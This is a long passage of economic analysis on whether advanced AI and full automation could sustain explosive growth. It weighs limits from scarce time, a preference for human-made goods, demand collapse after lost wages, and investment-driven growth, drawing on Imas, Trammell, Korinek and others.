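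The optimist's best examples are goods that nobody could buy before. In 1850 a rich Londoner who wanted to see Sydney had to spend months at sea. Today the flight takes less than a day, and a $1,500 ticket works out at about $70 an hour, several times what the average American spends per hour. Nobody in 1850 could have described a $70 hour in the air, and perhaps nobody now can describe a $7,400 hour. But the new good has to be expensive to make as well as pleasant. Suppose 700 machines work on a dinner instead of one. Spending per hour can keep rising if the diner can taste the difference, but it stalls if she stops noticing after the tenth machine, however much she would like to keep spending. The argument from time depends mainly on how much value people can pack into one hour, which time diaries do not measure.

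### Spending that takes no time

Some spending takes little or none of the buyer's attention. Part of today's $10.50 pays for rent on rooms that stand empty all day, for insurance and for medical care. Someone who takes her boat out twice a year may value having it the rest of the time too.

A house worth $10 million today, with a rental value of 5 percent a year, adds $500,000 to its owner's annual consumption, because national accountants count the rent that owners would otherwise pay for their homes. She would need 86 such houses to reach $43 million. Machines could build and maintain them, but every person would need room for 86 large houses, and it is hard to see how the last fifty would benefit anybody. Possessions that nobody uses can still be worth having as a convenience or a reserve, but each additional one adds less.

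Health is a more promising outlet for spending, because swallowing a pill takes a few seconds however much research went into it. As each hour becomes better, an extra hour is also worth more. A person who consumes $7,400 an hour would lose $43 million of consumption by dying a year early, so she has good reason to spend a large part of her income on staying alive. Limited time therefore increases this kind of spending, though its growth would still depend on how fast medicine improves.

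People can also spend on others. This raises the limit but doesn't remove it, because human recipients have 24-hour days too. The effect would be large at first, while billions of people still consume less in a day than an American does in a couple of hours, and small once everybody was rich. Some of what people pay for takes no consumer's time, such as a nature reserve that nobody visits, a cathedral that takes a century to build, or a telescope to look for distant planets. Rich people and governments already pay for such things, and the number of hours in a day doesn't limit how much they could spend on them. It wouldn't limit the consumption of AI systems either, if people came to count them as consumers.

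## The case that people will want human-made goods

Growth could fade even if people keep buying more every year, because of what they choose to buy. A robot may one day play the violin as well as any soloist, but its recital wouldn't be a human performance. If buyers care about that difference, some of their money will go to human-made goods, whose supply depends on the number of people and how long they work.

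Imas's 2026 essay *What will be scarce?* contains the fullest recent version of this argument. He credits earlier versions to the economist Adam Ozimek, to Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, and to the economist Philip Trammell. Krier argued that provenance, meaning who made a thing and how, stays scarce even when almost nothing else does. Trammell set out the case and then argued against it.

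Imas notes that cheap machine-made goods make people richer, because their incomes buy more. Richer people divide their spending differently. In the 2022 American Consumer Expenditure Survey, the top fifth of households by income spent about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth, and the gap was much wider for restaurants, entertainment and education. Imas also relies on an estimate by the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes, not falling prices, explain over three quarters of past shifts between sectors.

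Imas expects the money to move to what he calls the relational sector, where a person's involvement is part of what the customer pays for. It includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers and waiters as well as artists. He expects demand there to grow faster than income, drawing on the French philosopher René Girard's idea that people want things because other people want them. Imas adds that they want a thing more when others can't have it. People who buy Armani suits, for example, want more than warmth. Keynes said something similar about relative needs, and Imas also concludes that such wants are hard to satisfy.

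Imas means this largely as reassurance. The slump he described earlier happens only if rich owners have all they want. A want that is never satisfied gives them something to buy, and their spending becomes somebody's wages. He claims only that workers' share of national income won't fall to zero, not that it will stay at its present level. But the same taste that protects jobs can hold back growth, because when people spend more on human company, they mostly just bid up its price.

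### The arithmetic of the human share

Suppose human-made goods don't grow at all, machine-made goods grow by 50 percent a year, and people spend a steady 20 percent of their money on human-made goods. Real GDP then grows by 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 50 = 40 percent a year. If the share were a steady 40 percent, growth would still be 30 percent. A constant share lowers growth, but growth fades away only if the share keeps rising towards 100 percent.

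The effect on growth also depends on how long the shift takes. If the human share rose evenly from 20 to 100 percent over thirty years, growth would drop below 30 percent a year after seven or eight years and reach zero at the end. Output would by that point be about 200 times its starting level.

Estimates of how much of today's economy depends on a preference for human work vary widely with the definition. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of American GDP, and wages in that sector come to less than 0.6 percent. Imas's broader list of relational jobs covers nearly 50 million American workers, about 30 percent of the labour force. That figure overstates the preference for human work, since people do many of those jobs only because no machine can do them yet. Parents who pay for a nursery, for example, may insist on human carers, or they may just want their child to be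 safe.

Erdil and Besiroglu guessed that people would insist on a human for 5 to 10 percent of today's tasks. They then asked how far output could rise if machine goods became unlimited and only those tasks held it back. With f as the fraction of tasks that must stay human and σ as the elasticity of substitution, the formula simplifies to:

largest possible rise in output = (1 ÷ f)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

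| Tasks that must stay human | Goods replace one another poorly (σ = 1/3) | Goods replace one another better (σ ≈ 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89-fold | 36,000-fold |
| 10% | 32-fold | 3,200-fold |
| 25% | 8-fold | 128-fold |

Part of the rise comes from workers changing jobs. In the bottom left case, unlimited machine goods alone would double output. The remaining factor of four comes from everybody moving into the quarter of tasks that still need people, which can happen only once. If that share is 30 percent instead, matching the share of workers on Imas's list, the formula gives a rise of 6-fold or about 70-fold. At 30 percent growth a year, the economy would complete the smaller rise in seven years and the larger one in sixteen.

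Erdil and Besiroglu thought their favoured values left room for at least a thousandfold rise. But their calculation assumes homothetic preferences, and Imas's central argument is that tastes shift with income.

### How fast people tire of machine goods

Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, gives an example in which even a weak taste for human work ends up taking nearly all spending. Let K be the amount of machine goods a person has and L the amount of human-made goods:

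well-being = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine goods alone can bring this person up to 10 units of well-being. Human-made goods can add at most 1, so she can live very happily without them. L stays at 1 because the number of human workers is fixed, while K grows. Each additional machine good is worth less to her than the one before. Once she has plenty, doubling the quantity cuts the value of an extra one by more than half, so her total spending on machine goods falls. The middle column of the table shows how her budget changes.

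| Machine goods, compared with the start | Human share of spending, same kinds of machine good | Human share of spending, new kinds arriving in step |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 9% | 9% |
| 2× | 12% | 5% |
| 4× | 33% | 2% |
| 8× | 93% | 1% |
| 16× | over 99.9% | under 1% |

In the middle column, measured output never rises much above four times its starting level, however many machine goods there are. Human-made goods limit growth here as the slow good B does in the two-good economy, and the limit takes hold within four doublings.

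The right-hand column allows for new kinds of goods, which Trammell thinks the argument leaves out. If the number of kinds doubles each time machines double the quantity of goods, the person has the same amount of each kind as before and doesn't tire of any of them, so the human share shrinks towards zero.

The number of kinds of goods doesn't have to grow as fast as the quantity. In this example, when the quantity of machine goods rises 16-fold, the number of kinds has to rise only about fourfold to keep the human share at 9 percent. If the quantity rises a thousandfold, the number of kinds has to rise about 126-fold. So growth depends on how quickly inventors come up with new machine goods that people like as much, compared with how quickly people tire of each existing one. After full automation, the inventors would be machines too.

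### The Mongolian economist

Trammell thinks new goods have been winning this race for centuries. In a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he imagined a Mongolian economist in 1400 who sees horses, yurts, yogurt and singers. The economist reasons that people will get better at supplying the first three and will eventually have all they want of them, but that a song will take as long to sing as it always has. He concludes that everyone will end up spending all their money on singers.

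Singers still get close to nothing as a share of spending. The economist who expected them to get a large share assumed a fixed list of goods, but people invented new ones, such as cars and smartphones. Past some point, nobody would trade their first phone for another doubling of their herd.

Coca-Cola is a more recent example. The company controls how much it produces, so it is in a stronger position than workers, who compete with one another. Yet the original drink's share of American soda sales has fallen from over half in 1940 to under a fifth, because rivals kept inventing other drinks. Some customers will pay extra for the authentic drink, but too few to protect its share.

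Imas argues that factory shirts and chairs drove out handmade ones because most households were poor enough to take the cheap version, and that spending can swing back once the cheap version costs next to nothing. He also thinks singers are the wrong comparison, since people want humans in care and teaching as well as on stage. His second point is stronger. Nursing, teaching and haircuts have kept their share of spending, but machines couldn't do them, so history doesn't show how much of that came from a preference for human workers. If buyers turn out to want people in even half of such jobs, the Mongolian economist was roughly right about services, though wrong about singing.

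Both men cite the same study of American spending, by the economist Joachim Hubmer. In *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (2023), Hubmer found that the richer a household is, the larger the fraction of its budget it spends on goods whose supply chains use a lot of labour. Imas takes this as a sign of where everyone's money will go. But Hubmer also found that the labour share, the fraction of national income paid for work, had fallen even though the country had become richer, because producers kept finding new uses for machines. Trammell puts more weight on this second result. (Imas told Patel that some of the apparent fall may come from changes in accounting.)

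In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell said he distrusts comparisons between rich and poor households in a single year. He noted that the rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, yet people today, who are hundreds of times richer than people were then, spend almost nothing on performers. Looking at a medieval Englishman with 40 times the average income of his day doesn't help predict how an American with $40,000 spends his money, because the two could not buy the same things. This seems logically right to me, and it weakens Imas's appeal to how billionaires live now.

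Trammell is asking who will earn the income, though, and only his argument about new machine-made goods supports explosive growth. He also lists other things that will stay scarce and could take spending away from human workers, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts and clear flight paths for private jets. Machines can't multiply those either, so if spending shifts from singers to beachfront, workers lose out and growth still slows.

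### Experiments on who made it

The evidence for Imas's psychological claim starts with *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (2024), in which Imas and Madarász offered people a product and varied how many others they barred from getting it. The more people they barred, the more the rest would pay. By Imas's account, willingness to pay roughly doubled when buyers learned that a random group would be left out. The buyers were anonymous, so they weren't showing off, and they couldn't infer anything about quality from the exclusion because it was random. In auctions, randomly shutting out some bidders raised the bids of the others, and raised expected revenue by more than bringing in extra bidders did.

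These experiments tested exclusivity, and the product was the same whoever got it. To connect exclusivity with human work, Imas ran another experiment with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid real money for art prints. Each bidder learned whether a person or AI had made the print, and whether it was the only copy or one of many. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of human-made prints and 21 percent to that of AI-made ones. Imas attributes this difference to people seeing anything made with AI as endlessly reproducible, whatever the seller promises.

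Imas described the experiment slightly differently to Patel, saying that the choice was between one copy and 500, and that the number of copies made no difference for AI prints. He doesn't give the number of bidders in the essay, so it is hard to say how precise the 21 percent is. On either account the premium is at least twice as large for human work as for AI work, but the experiment used art prints, and art is where one would most expect such a gap.

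Even a reliable premium of 44 percent would have little effect on growth. If a tenth of all spending goes to human-made goods and exclusivity then raises their price by 44 percent, their share of spending rises to about 14 percent and stays there. The share would approach 100 percent only if the premium kept growing as people got richer, which the experiments didn't test.

They also leave open whether exclusivity needs a human maker. In an Empiricrafting interview, Alex Imas suggested that a man who spends his days in virtual reality would still pay enormous sums for a video-game item that nobody else could have. A machine could design that item. Selling a single copy adds almost nothing to real output, however much the buyer pays, so demand for exclusive goods could absorb spending without adding to growth, even if nobody cared who made them.

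Other experiments change only the label. A study described by Columbia Business School used 28 images, half of them lesser-known works by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol and half AI imitations of those styles. In a pretest, people generally couldn't tell which were which, even when they felt sure they could. In *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, people valued art less when it was labelled as AI-made, even when AI had only assisted a human artist. ECU's *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026) reports a similar preference. If people can't see the difference, the premium for human-made work depends on their trusting the label, and sellers of machine-made work have a good reason to falsify it.

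The preference for human-made goods also seems to vary with the product. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2021), whom Erdil and Besiroglu cite, found that people prefer human over robotic labour more strongly for products that express who the buyer is, which describes a wedding ring better than a dishwasher.

Most of this research records what people say, but Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether they act on it. They had GPT-4 write a short story, told some of their 654 participants that a person had written it and others that AI had, and then asked how much they would pay or work to read the ending. Readers rated the story lower when they thought AI had written it, but they offered about as much to finish it. A story can be copied for free, while a print may be the only one. Perhaps people pay extra for human work mainly when they can own something that others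 can't, which would exclude most writing, music and film.

### What people pay for

Imas's favourite real case is Starbucks. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason for hope* that the company spent years cutting staff and automating processes, then reversed course under its chief executive, Brian Niccol. It brought back ceramic mugs, comfortable seats and handwritten notes on cups, and hired more baristas per shop. Niccol said that these changes led more customers to stay in the cafés.

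The Starbucks case is useful because the machines already existed and the company had a strong motive to use them. But several things changed at once, and customers may have liked the chairs or the shorter wait that comes with more staff. Neither Imas nor Lichtenberg gives sales figures. Starbucks also told Lichtenberg that it will still use AI wherever the technology helps the people in its shops.

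Trammell, by contrast, thinks many passengers already prefer a Waymo, a driverless taxi, to an Uber, and that nearly everyone will in the long run. He argues that because people's time is limited, they give up more by spending an hour with a human performer, driver or guide as machine-made experiences improve. Once an hour of machine entertainment is worth more to them than an hour of human entertainment, he says, they wouldn't choose the human kind even if it were free. He compares free human entertainment to free rides on slow, bumpy horses.

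Therapy is a harder case for Imas than taxis, since few passengers book a taxi to meet the driver. He told Patel he often hears that people will come to see an AI therapist as simply better and stop needing a human's empathy, and he called the question "really complicated". He said machines could take over the paperwork that makes up much of a doctor's job, while patients might still pay more to have a person deliver the diagnosis. That would keep doctors employed, but if the human part of each visit shrank to ten minutes, most of what patients bought would be machine work, which can grow.

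Nobody has measured how much more people would pay to have a human involved in most services, or how that changes with income. Imas acknowledged this and called for a "Manhattan Project for data". Without that data, the case for a large human share rests on a few experiments and on how rich people live now.

People may also satisfy much of their taste for company without paying for it. Collier's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* looks at groups who didn't build their lives around work, to see what people do when relationships are all that is left. French courtiers had feasts with hundreds of costumed servants, but they spent most of their time on gossip and intrigue. Upper-class women in an American city in the 1980s sat on charity boards, and working-class Bostonians in the 1950s talked in each other's kitchens until late at night. Friends and relatives provide this company for free, so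 wanting more of it would do little to raise the human share of spending.

### Whether the taste will last

People still pay to watch Magnus Carlsen play chess, though computers have played better for decades, and Trammell grants that even a huge research effort might not produce entertainment that people prefer to the best human players. He still considers this preference weak protection for human workers. For centuries people had to hire other people because nothing else could do the work. Once that is no longer true, only being human will set human workers apart, and most products that had only their identity to sell have slowly declined.

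Imas argued to Patel that evolution should preserve or even strengthen the preference for human company, because people who have it are more likely to find partners and have children than people who are content with machines. Patel replied that this depends on how reproduction happens in future. A bigger problem is that explosive growth would transform the economy within a single generation, too quickly for natural selection to matter. The outcome depends on whether people alive now change their minds once machines are good company, and children who grow up with such machines may accept them more easily than their parents do.

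Differences in saving would work faster than differences in birth rates. Suppose two people start with equal wealth that earns 30 percent a year. One spends half of her returns on human-made goods and the other reinvests everything. After twenty years the second owns 92 percent of their combined wealth, and the first one's taste for human-made goods has little effect on what the economy produces. Trammell expects something like this among the very rich, some of whom already seem to care more about owning productive assets than about consuming. Imas answered that if people tire of what machines make, the returns on owning machines will fall, and the rich will then have more reason to spend instead of reinvesting, as the great industrialists of the past did when they ended up building libraries.

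## The case that lost wages will leave output unsold

The remaining objection is that many people couldn't afford what machines produce, even if they wanted it and had time to enjoy it. Workers now receive about 60 percent of national income. If machines did all the work and that income disappeared, firms might lose most of their customers, while the machines' owners might already have all they wanted.

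### From Martin Ford to the Citrini scenario

The technology writer Martin Ford argued in *The Lights in the Tunnel*, which Imas discusses, that an economy built on mass production must decline once machines replace most workers, because workers are "the same individuals who buy the products produced". The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in *Who Owns the Future* that automation could shrink the economy by leaving most people unable to buy what technology can make. Both arguments are incomplete, because the money a firm saves on wages goes to customers as lower prices or to owners as profit, and spending falls only if they don't use it.

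The idea reached Wall Street in February 2026, when the investment research firm Citrini Research published an essay, written with Alap Shah and presented as a memo from June 2028. Its opening, reprinted in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, describes it as "a scenario, not a prediction". In the scenario, AI brings record profits, and then mass layoffs ruin the consumers whom firms depend on. Unemployment reaches 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 share index falls by 38 percent (Lichtenberg 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). Share prices dipped in the week the essay came out, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that a work of fiction may have been partly responsible. The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal within days.

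Citrini calls the problem "ghost GDP", which Fortune (2026) explains as output that adds to the national accounts but never circulates, because machines buy nothing for themselves. But every sale is income to someone, so the money stops circulating only if the people who receive it neither spend nor invest it.

### An island with too many coconuts

Imas tells a parable, suggested by Tom Cunningham, in which that happens. On an island, 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more. The workers use the owners' nets and ladders and spend all their wages on food. Then someone invents a net that fishes by itself. The workers move to the coconut groves, fish becomes cheap, and they may eat better than before.

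Next, someone invents an automatic coconut harvester. The workers have no other jobs to move to, so they earn nothing and buy nothing. Together, the owners still want 200 fish and coconuts a day, though the machines could supply 10,000, so output falls by the amount the workers used to eat.

A reader commented that some wages would survive because somebody has to make the harvesters, but under full automation machines would make those too. A bigger problem for the argument is that the workers are idle as well as hungry, so they could make their own nets and trade with one another unless the owners kept them off the beach and out of the groves. The collapse therefore depends on who controls the land as well as on who owns the machines.

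### The arithmetic of a demand collapse

Imas turns the parable into a short-run model, in which firms make only what people will buy and leave the rest of their machines idle. Households spend a fixed amount whatever their income, which he calls baseline consumption. They also spend part of each extra dollar they receive, their marginal propensity to consume. Workers spend 90 cents of it and owners 20 cents, so the average depends on the labour share:

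average propensity = labour share × 0.9 + (1 − labour share) × 0.2

output = baseline consumption ÷ (1 − average propensity)

Baseline consumption is divided by one minus the average propensity because one person's spending is another person's income, part of which that person spends in turn. Before automation, the labour share is 0.60, the average propensity is 0.62 and baseline consumption is 38, so output is 38 ÷ 0.38, or 100.

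Automation then cuts the labour share to 0.05 and prices by 30 percent. The average propensity drops to 0.235. People buy more at the lower prices, but they already have nearly enough, so baseline consumption rises only to 40. Output is 40 ÷ 0.765, or about 52, which is roughly half its previous level even though the economy could produce far more than before.

Imas takes some comfort from the thought that the labour share would have to fall a long way before output shrank. In his own example it would not, because any fall below 57 percent is enough. The threshold depends on how much more people buy when prices drop:

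| Baseline consumption after automation | Output shrinks if the labour share falls below |
|---|---|
| 38 (no rise) | 60% |
| 40 (Imas's example) | 57% |
| 50 | 43% |
| 60 | 29% |
| 80 | never |

If cheaper goods led people to raise their baseline purchases from 38 to 80, every wage in the economy could disappear without reducing output. Imas chose 40 to illustrate people who have nearly enough, and didn't estimate it from data. So the size of the slump depends heavily on how limited wants are, even though this argument starts from lost wages.

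### Savings with nowhere to go

The result depends mostly on the assumption that saving leads to no investment. Suppose output stayed at 100 after automation and households bought 63.5 of it. If firms bought the other 36.5 as new machines, nothing would go unsold. Imas calls zero investment a strong assumption and makes it to isolate the effect of moving income from workers to owners.

Normally, interest rates help match saving with investment. When people want to save more than firms want to borrow, rates fall, and more projects become worth the cost of a loan. Economists call the rate that keeps the economy at full capacity the natural rate. Central banks can't cut rates far below zero, because savers could hold cash instead. If the natural rate is below that floor, borrowing stays too expensive, and firms cut production until people are poor enough to save no more than firms invest.

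Imas's second version adds investment and an interest-rate floor. Investment starts at 15 percent of output, and each dollar of yearly output requires three dollars of capital. After the labour share collapses, investment would have to exceed 50 percent of output to keep output at 100, which Imas considers unrealistic unless many more profitable projects appear. Instead, output falls to about 37, and the capital stock shrinks by a similar amount. These numbers work out if baseline consumption doesn't rise at all, so this version also assumes more limited wants than the first.

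With the same numbers, capital would grow by about 13 percent a year if owners instead invested a little over half of output. Replacing worn-out capital takes 15 percent of output, and any investment beyond that adds to the stock.

In Fornaro and Wolf's *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (2026), automation can cause a slump or a boom, depending on how the central bank responds. Their model assumes that workers spend all their wages and rich households value wealth for its own sake. If the central bank doesn't react to more automation, consumption falls, firms expect weak sales and invest less, and a slump follows, with high productivity and high unemployment. If it keeps everyone in work, investment rises first and consumption later, and workers eventually consume more even though their share of income is smaller.

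Firms that automate need fewer workers, so real wages have to fall for everyone to have a job. Employers seldom cut nominal wages, so the fall has to come through higher prices, and the central bank has to tolerate the inflation. At first, firms want so many new machines that the natural interest rate rises. Over time, weak spending by workers pulls it down, possibly below zero, where the floor on interest rates becomes a problem. An explosively growing economy might stay in the early stage for as long as its firms keep wanting more machines.

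Fornaro and Wolf suggest employment subsidies, which lower firms' costs and support workers' incomes. The subsidies would help only while firms still had jobs to offer. Fornaro and Wolf don't predict a slump or call it the most likely outcome.

### Firms that automate away each other's customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why firms might knowingly lay off the people who buy their products. Suppose a firm saves $70 by replacing a worker who costs $100 with AI that costs $30. The worker makes up 30 percent of his lost pay elsewhere and spends half of his income on what this industry sells, so the industry loses $35 of sales. If seven firms share the market equally, his employer loses only $5 of those sales, and its rivals lose the other $30.

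Each firm weighs a $70 saving against its own $5 loss, although the industry as a whole loses $35. Each further task also costs more to automate than the last. Under the costs that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume, every firm automates 65 percent of its tasks, although the seven firms' joint profit would be highest at 35 percent. This leaves both owners and workers worse off. A firm wouldn't gain by holding back alone, because its rivals' layoffs would still reduce its sales. A monopolist would automate less because it would bear the whole $35 loss.

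Better AI makes the problem worse. Each firm hopes to use it to take customers from its rivals, but none succeeds when all of them try. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that neither a basic income nor a tax on profits changes a firm's incentive to automate the next task. A tax on each automated task, $30 in this example, would remove the excess automation.

But nothing goes unsold in the paper's main model. The industry's output stays the same and the price falls until customers buy all of it, so the harm is to profits and wages. The model also covers only one industry in one period, and it leaves out any money owners don't spend there. If switching to AI cost nothing, owners who spent half of each $70 saving on the industry's products would replace all $35 of lost sales.

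Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas believe the outcome would be worse in a model with many industries, because layoffs in one would reduce sales in the others. But such a model would also give owners more things to buy and more places to invest, so the overall effect is unclear. They accept that layoffs are still too few for their mechanism to show up in the data.

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, adds a spiral in which weak sales squeeze profits and firms respond by automating faster. If new kinds of work appear fast enough, they may absorb the displaced workers. Otherwise, labour's share of income may settle at a lower level or fall to zero. Chen, an electrical engineer, also points out that the best-paid fifth of Americans account for roughly 47 to 65 percent of consumer spending, and that many of them do office work that AI could take over. Laying them off would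 reduce sales more than laying off the same number of lower-paid workers.

Chen calls the paper a stress test, not a forecast. Its dividing line between a steady decline and a runaway one is doubtful, because the equation in its proof implies that faster displacement makes the economy more stable, the reverse of the stated result. Chen also defines ghost GDP as the gap between growth in output and growth in wages. This gap is a falling labour share, and it does not show whether owners spend what they receive.

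### Low wages and a shrinking stock of machines

An economy can also shrink because people save too little. The economist Seth Benzell and colleagues modelled this in *Robots Are Us* (2015), which Imas describes alongside his own model. In their economy, machines and software produce corn, which stands for mass-produced goods. Only people can provide "prayers", which stand for personal services. Everyone works when young and lives on savings when old, and those savings pay for the machines.

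Suppose software starts to last longer. Coders do well at first, because their work keeps its value. Then old code piles up and firms need less new code. Coders move into the other kind of work, providing prayers, and wages fall in both. Young people then have less to save, so the economy builds fewer machines, which lowers wages again.

In one simulation by Benzell and colleagues, people have a saving propensity of 0.2. National income first rises by 7.8 percent, then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting level. The capital stock shrinks by 65 percent and wages fall by 25 percent. With a saving propensity of 0.85, the same technology leaves people permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments would have a long time to respond.

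In this case, everything the economy makes is sold, and people still don't have enough. The problem is too little saving, whereas in Imas's model owners save more than firms can use. Too little saving would matter for explosive growth, which needs a large part of output to go into new machines. It could happen even under full automation, since Imas notes that capital can still shrink if income moves from people who save to people who spend. A government worried about unsold goods would give money to people likely to spend it, but if it were worried about a shortage of machines, it would give the money to people likely to save it.

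### Why Imas thinks it improbable

The hosts of Empiricrafting, including Benzell, asked Imas whether AI could make the economy shrink, and he said "probably not". Too many things would have to go wrong together: income would have to move to people who spend little of it, their savings would have to go unused, interest rates would have to hit a floor, and governments would have to do nothing.

For output to go unsold, the owners' wants must also have a hard limit. Imas told Patel that owners would keep buying even if they enjoyed each extra purchase a little less. He expects AI to create new things to want, as earlier inventors did with air conditioning and video games. Patel found it even harder to believe that investment would dry up, because he thought people who owned machines able to do any job would surely want more data centres to run them. Objectors can answer that a data centre still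 has to earn back its cost by helping to sell something, but they then need to explain why no use for it would be profitable.

Andrey Fradkin, the other Empiricrafting host, suggested that a competent central bank could also get round the interest-rate floor by creating enough inflation to prevent the slump. Inflation makes money lose value, so people who borrow at zero interest repay less in real terms than they borrowed. Benzell recalled that the economy did get stuck at the floor after the 2008 financial crisis, but thought that timid policy might explain this. Imas added that the crisis began when people discovered they were poorer than they had believed, whereas explosive growth would make the economy much richer and its problems easier to fix.

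He also expects politicians to act. He cited to Patel Andy Hall's observation that a two percent rise in unemployment completely changes politics, and said the pandemic had shown how quickly governments can spend in an emergency. The Citrini scenario has unemployment above 10 percent, which would be very hard to ignore. Imas worries more about a slow loss of good jobs. American telephone operators lost theirs over about twenty years from 1920, and many ended up in worse-paid work. A decline like that could weaken spending for a long time without looking like an emergency.

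Other economists doubt that AI would shrink the economy. In *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (Greenberg, 2026), Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia said he had seen nobody predict a negative effect on GDP and called it "a hard case to make". But growth can be positive and still fall far short of 30 percent. Imas says both models make him expect less from advanced AI than forecasts that look only at supply.

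### A slump or a lasting limit

A slump leaves machines idle, so a government can end it by getting money to people who will spend it. In Imas's first example, output would return to 100 if the government moved about 52 percent of national income from owners to workers. Almost no government collects that much in tax today, but a government could borrow part of the money cheaply because owners would have savings with no other use. It could also act earlier by giving everyone a share in the machines.

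Returning to 100 is not explosive growth, though. With baseline consumption at 40 and no investment, output in Imas's model can't exceed 40 ÷ 0.1, or 400, even if workers receive all income. Workers save 10 cents of each extra dollar, and without investment their savings, like the owners', don't buy any output. At 30 percent growth a year, output would rise from 100 to that limit in a little over five years.

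The ceiling of 400 comes partly from using a short-run formula over a longer period. Families that stay rich for years get used to spending more, so their baseline consumption would rise. But as long as people save part of their income, transfers alone can't keep demand growing, and somebody has to find a use for the savings.

Lost wages could hold growth down for decades only if governments left most people without an income for that long. If governments provided one, growth could still stall because people wanted little more or because few new machines were worth building, but not because people who wanted goods had no money.

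## The case that investment can replace consumption

Owners who want no more goods could still use their income to build machines. Those machines would make more output the next year, the owners could use that output to build more machines, and the economy could keep growing even if people consumed hardly any more. On this view, limited wants and limited hours hold back only consumption, which could shrink to a tiny share of the economy.

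### Machines that make machines

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the growth models behind this view. In the simplest, machines can do everything that workers do, so output soon depends almost entirely on how many machines there are:

output = productivity × stock of machines

growth rate = saving rate × productivity − depreciation

Productivity here means a machine's yearly output divided by the cost of a new machine, and depreciation is the fraction of machines that wear out each year. Suppose a $100 machine makes $80 of output a year, owners invest half of all output, and a tenth of the machines wear out each year. The economy then grows by 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.1, or 30 percent a year, without any new technology. Growth would be 6 percent if owners invested only a fifth of output, and 70 percent if they invested all of it.

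So this economy grows faster when owners lose interest in consumption. In Imas's models, the same loss of interest causes a slump because the extra saving doesn't lead to extra investment.

With a constant saving rate, consumption grows as fast as output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out a purer case, in which people consume only what they need to live and reinvest all other income. He presented the model at Princeton in 1932, and it appeared in English as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann 1945). In it, industries make goods out of one another's goods, and workers' food and shelter count as inputs, much like fuel.

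Suppose that a robot makes 2.6 tonnes of steel in a year and then wears out, while an automatic factory turns each tonne of steel into 0.65 of a robot. An economy that starts with 100 robots and 200 tonnes of steel has 130 robots and 260 tonnes a year later, and 169 robots and 338 tonnes the year after that. Both grow by 30 percent a year, although nobody consumes either. If a robot costs as much as two tonnes of steel, owners of robots and owners of steel also earn 30 percent a year. Von Neumann proved that the growth rate and the interest rate are equal in an economy of this kind, and that technology alone determines them.

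If owners consume part of their profits, growth falls below the interest rate. According to HET Website's *Von Neumann System*, growth then equals the interest rate multiplied by the share of profits that owners save. If the robot owners consumed a fifth of their 30 percent return, the economy would grow by 24 percent.

Von Neumann had to assume that the supply of labour could expand without limit. This is unrealistic for human workers, but after full automation it would be roughly true, because factories could build more robots. He also assumed that people reinvest everything beyond necessities, and he didn't ask why they would.

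### The shrinking share of consumption

Investment could make up most of output even if people consumed more than necessities. In the earlier example, consumption stayed flat, so its share of output fell to about 4 percent after ten years of 30 percent growth. In the next table, consumption starts at 70 percent of output and grows by 2 percent a year, as it might in a rich country today. Starting output is 100, and figures are rounded.

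| Years | Output | Consumption | Everything else | Consumption share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 5 | 371 | 77 | 294 | 21% |
| 10 | 1,379 | 85 | 1,293 | 6% |
| 20 | 19,005 | 104 | 18,901 | 0.5% |

Investment and government purchases together have to nearly double in the first year, but by the tenth they need to grow by only about 32 percent a year. After twenty years the economy is 190 times larger, but people consume only about 50 percent more than at the start. If governments bought little, investment would approach 94 percent of output within ten years, and no country has ever invested anything close to that share.

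The share falls this way only if the prices of consumer goods and machines move together. Trammell and Korinek also describe an economy in which machines can build machines without human help, but making consumer goods still requires human workers. Consumption then grows more slowly than the stock of machines, even if people want much more. In this economy, consumer goods become more expensive relative to machines, just fast enough to keep consumption's share of spending constant. If that share were half, and the stock of machines grew by 30 percent a year and consumption by about 3 percent, real GDP would grow by about 16 percent a year.

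### Why satisfied owners might not save

In the table's last row, owners have built an enormous stock of machines and consume almost none of what it makes. Whether anyone would choose this depends on why they save. Economists usually assume that people save in order to consume later, and they describe the choice with a rule:

consumption growth = (interest rate − impatience) ÷ curvature

Impatience is the rate at which a person discounts later enjoyment merely because it comes later. Curvature is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar to her falls when her consumption rises by 1 percent.

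Suppose she invests a dollar at 30 percent a year for twenty years. It grows to $190, and her consumption doubles over the same period. With a curvature of 1, each dollar is then worth half as much to her as a dollar today, so the $190 is worth $95. With a curvature of 14, the doubling cuts the value of a dollar about 16,000-fold, so the $190 is worth about one cent and she is better off spending the dollar now.

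The next table applies the rule to an owner whose only income is a 30 percent return on her machines and whose impatience is 2 percent. Income here means what is left after she replaces worn-out machines. She saves just enough for her stock of machines to grow as fast as her consumption.

| Curvature | Growth of consumption that she chooses | Share of income saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 93% |
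| 2 | 14% | 47% |
| 4 | 7% | 23% |
| 14 | 2% | 7% |

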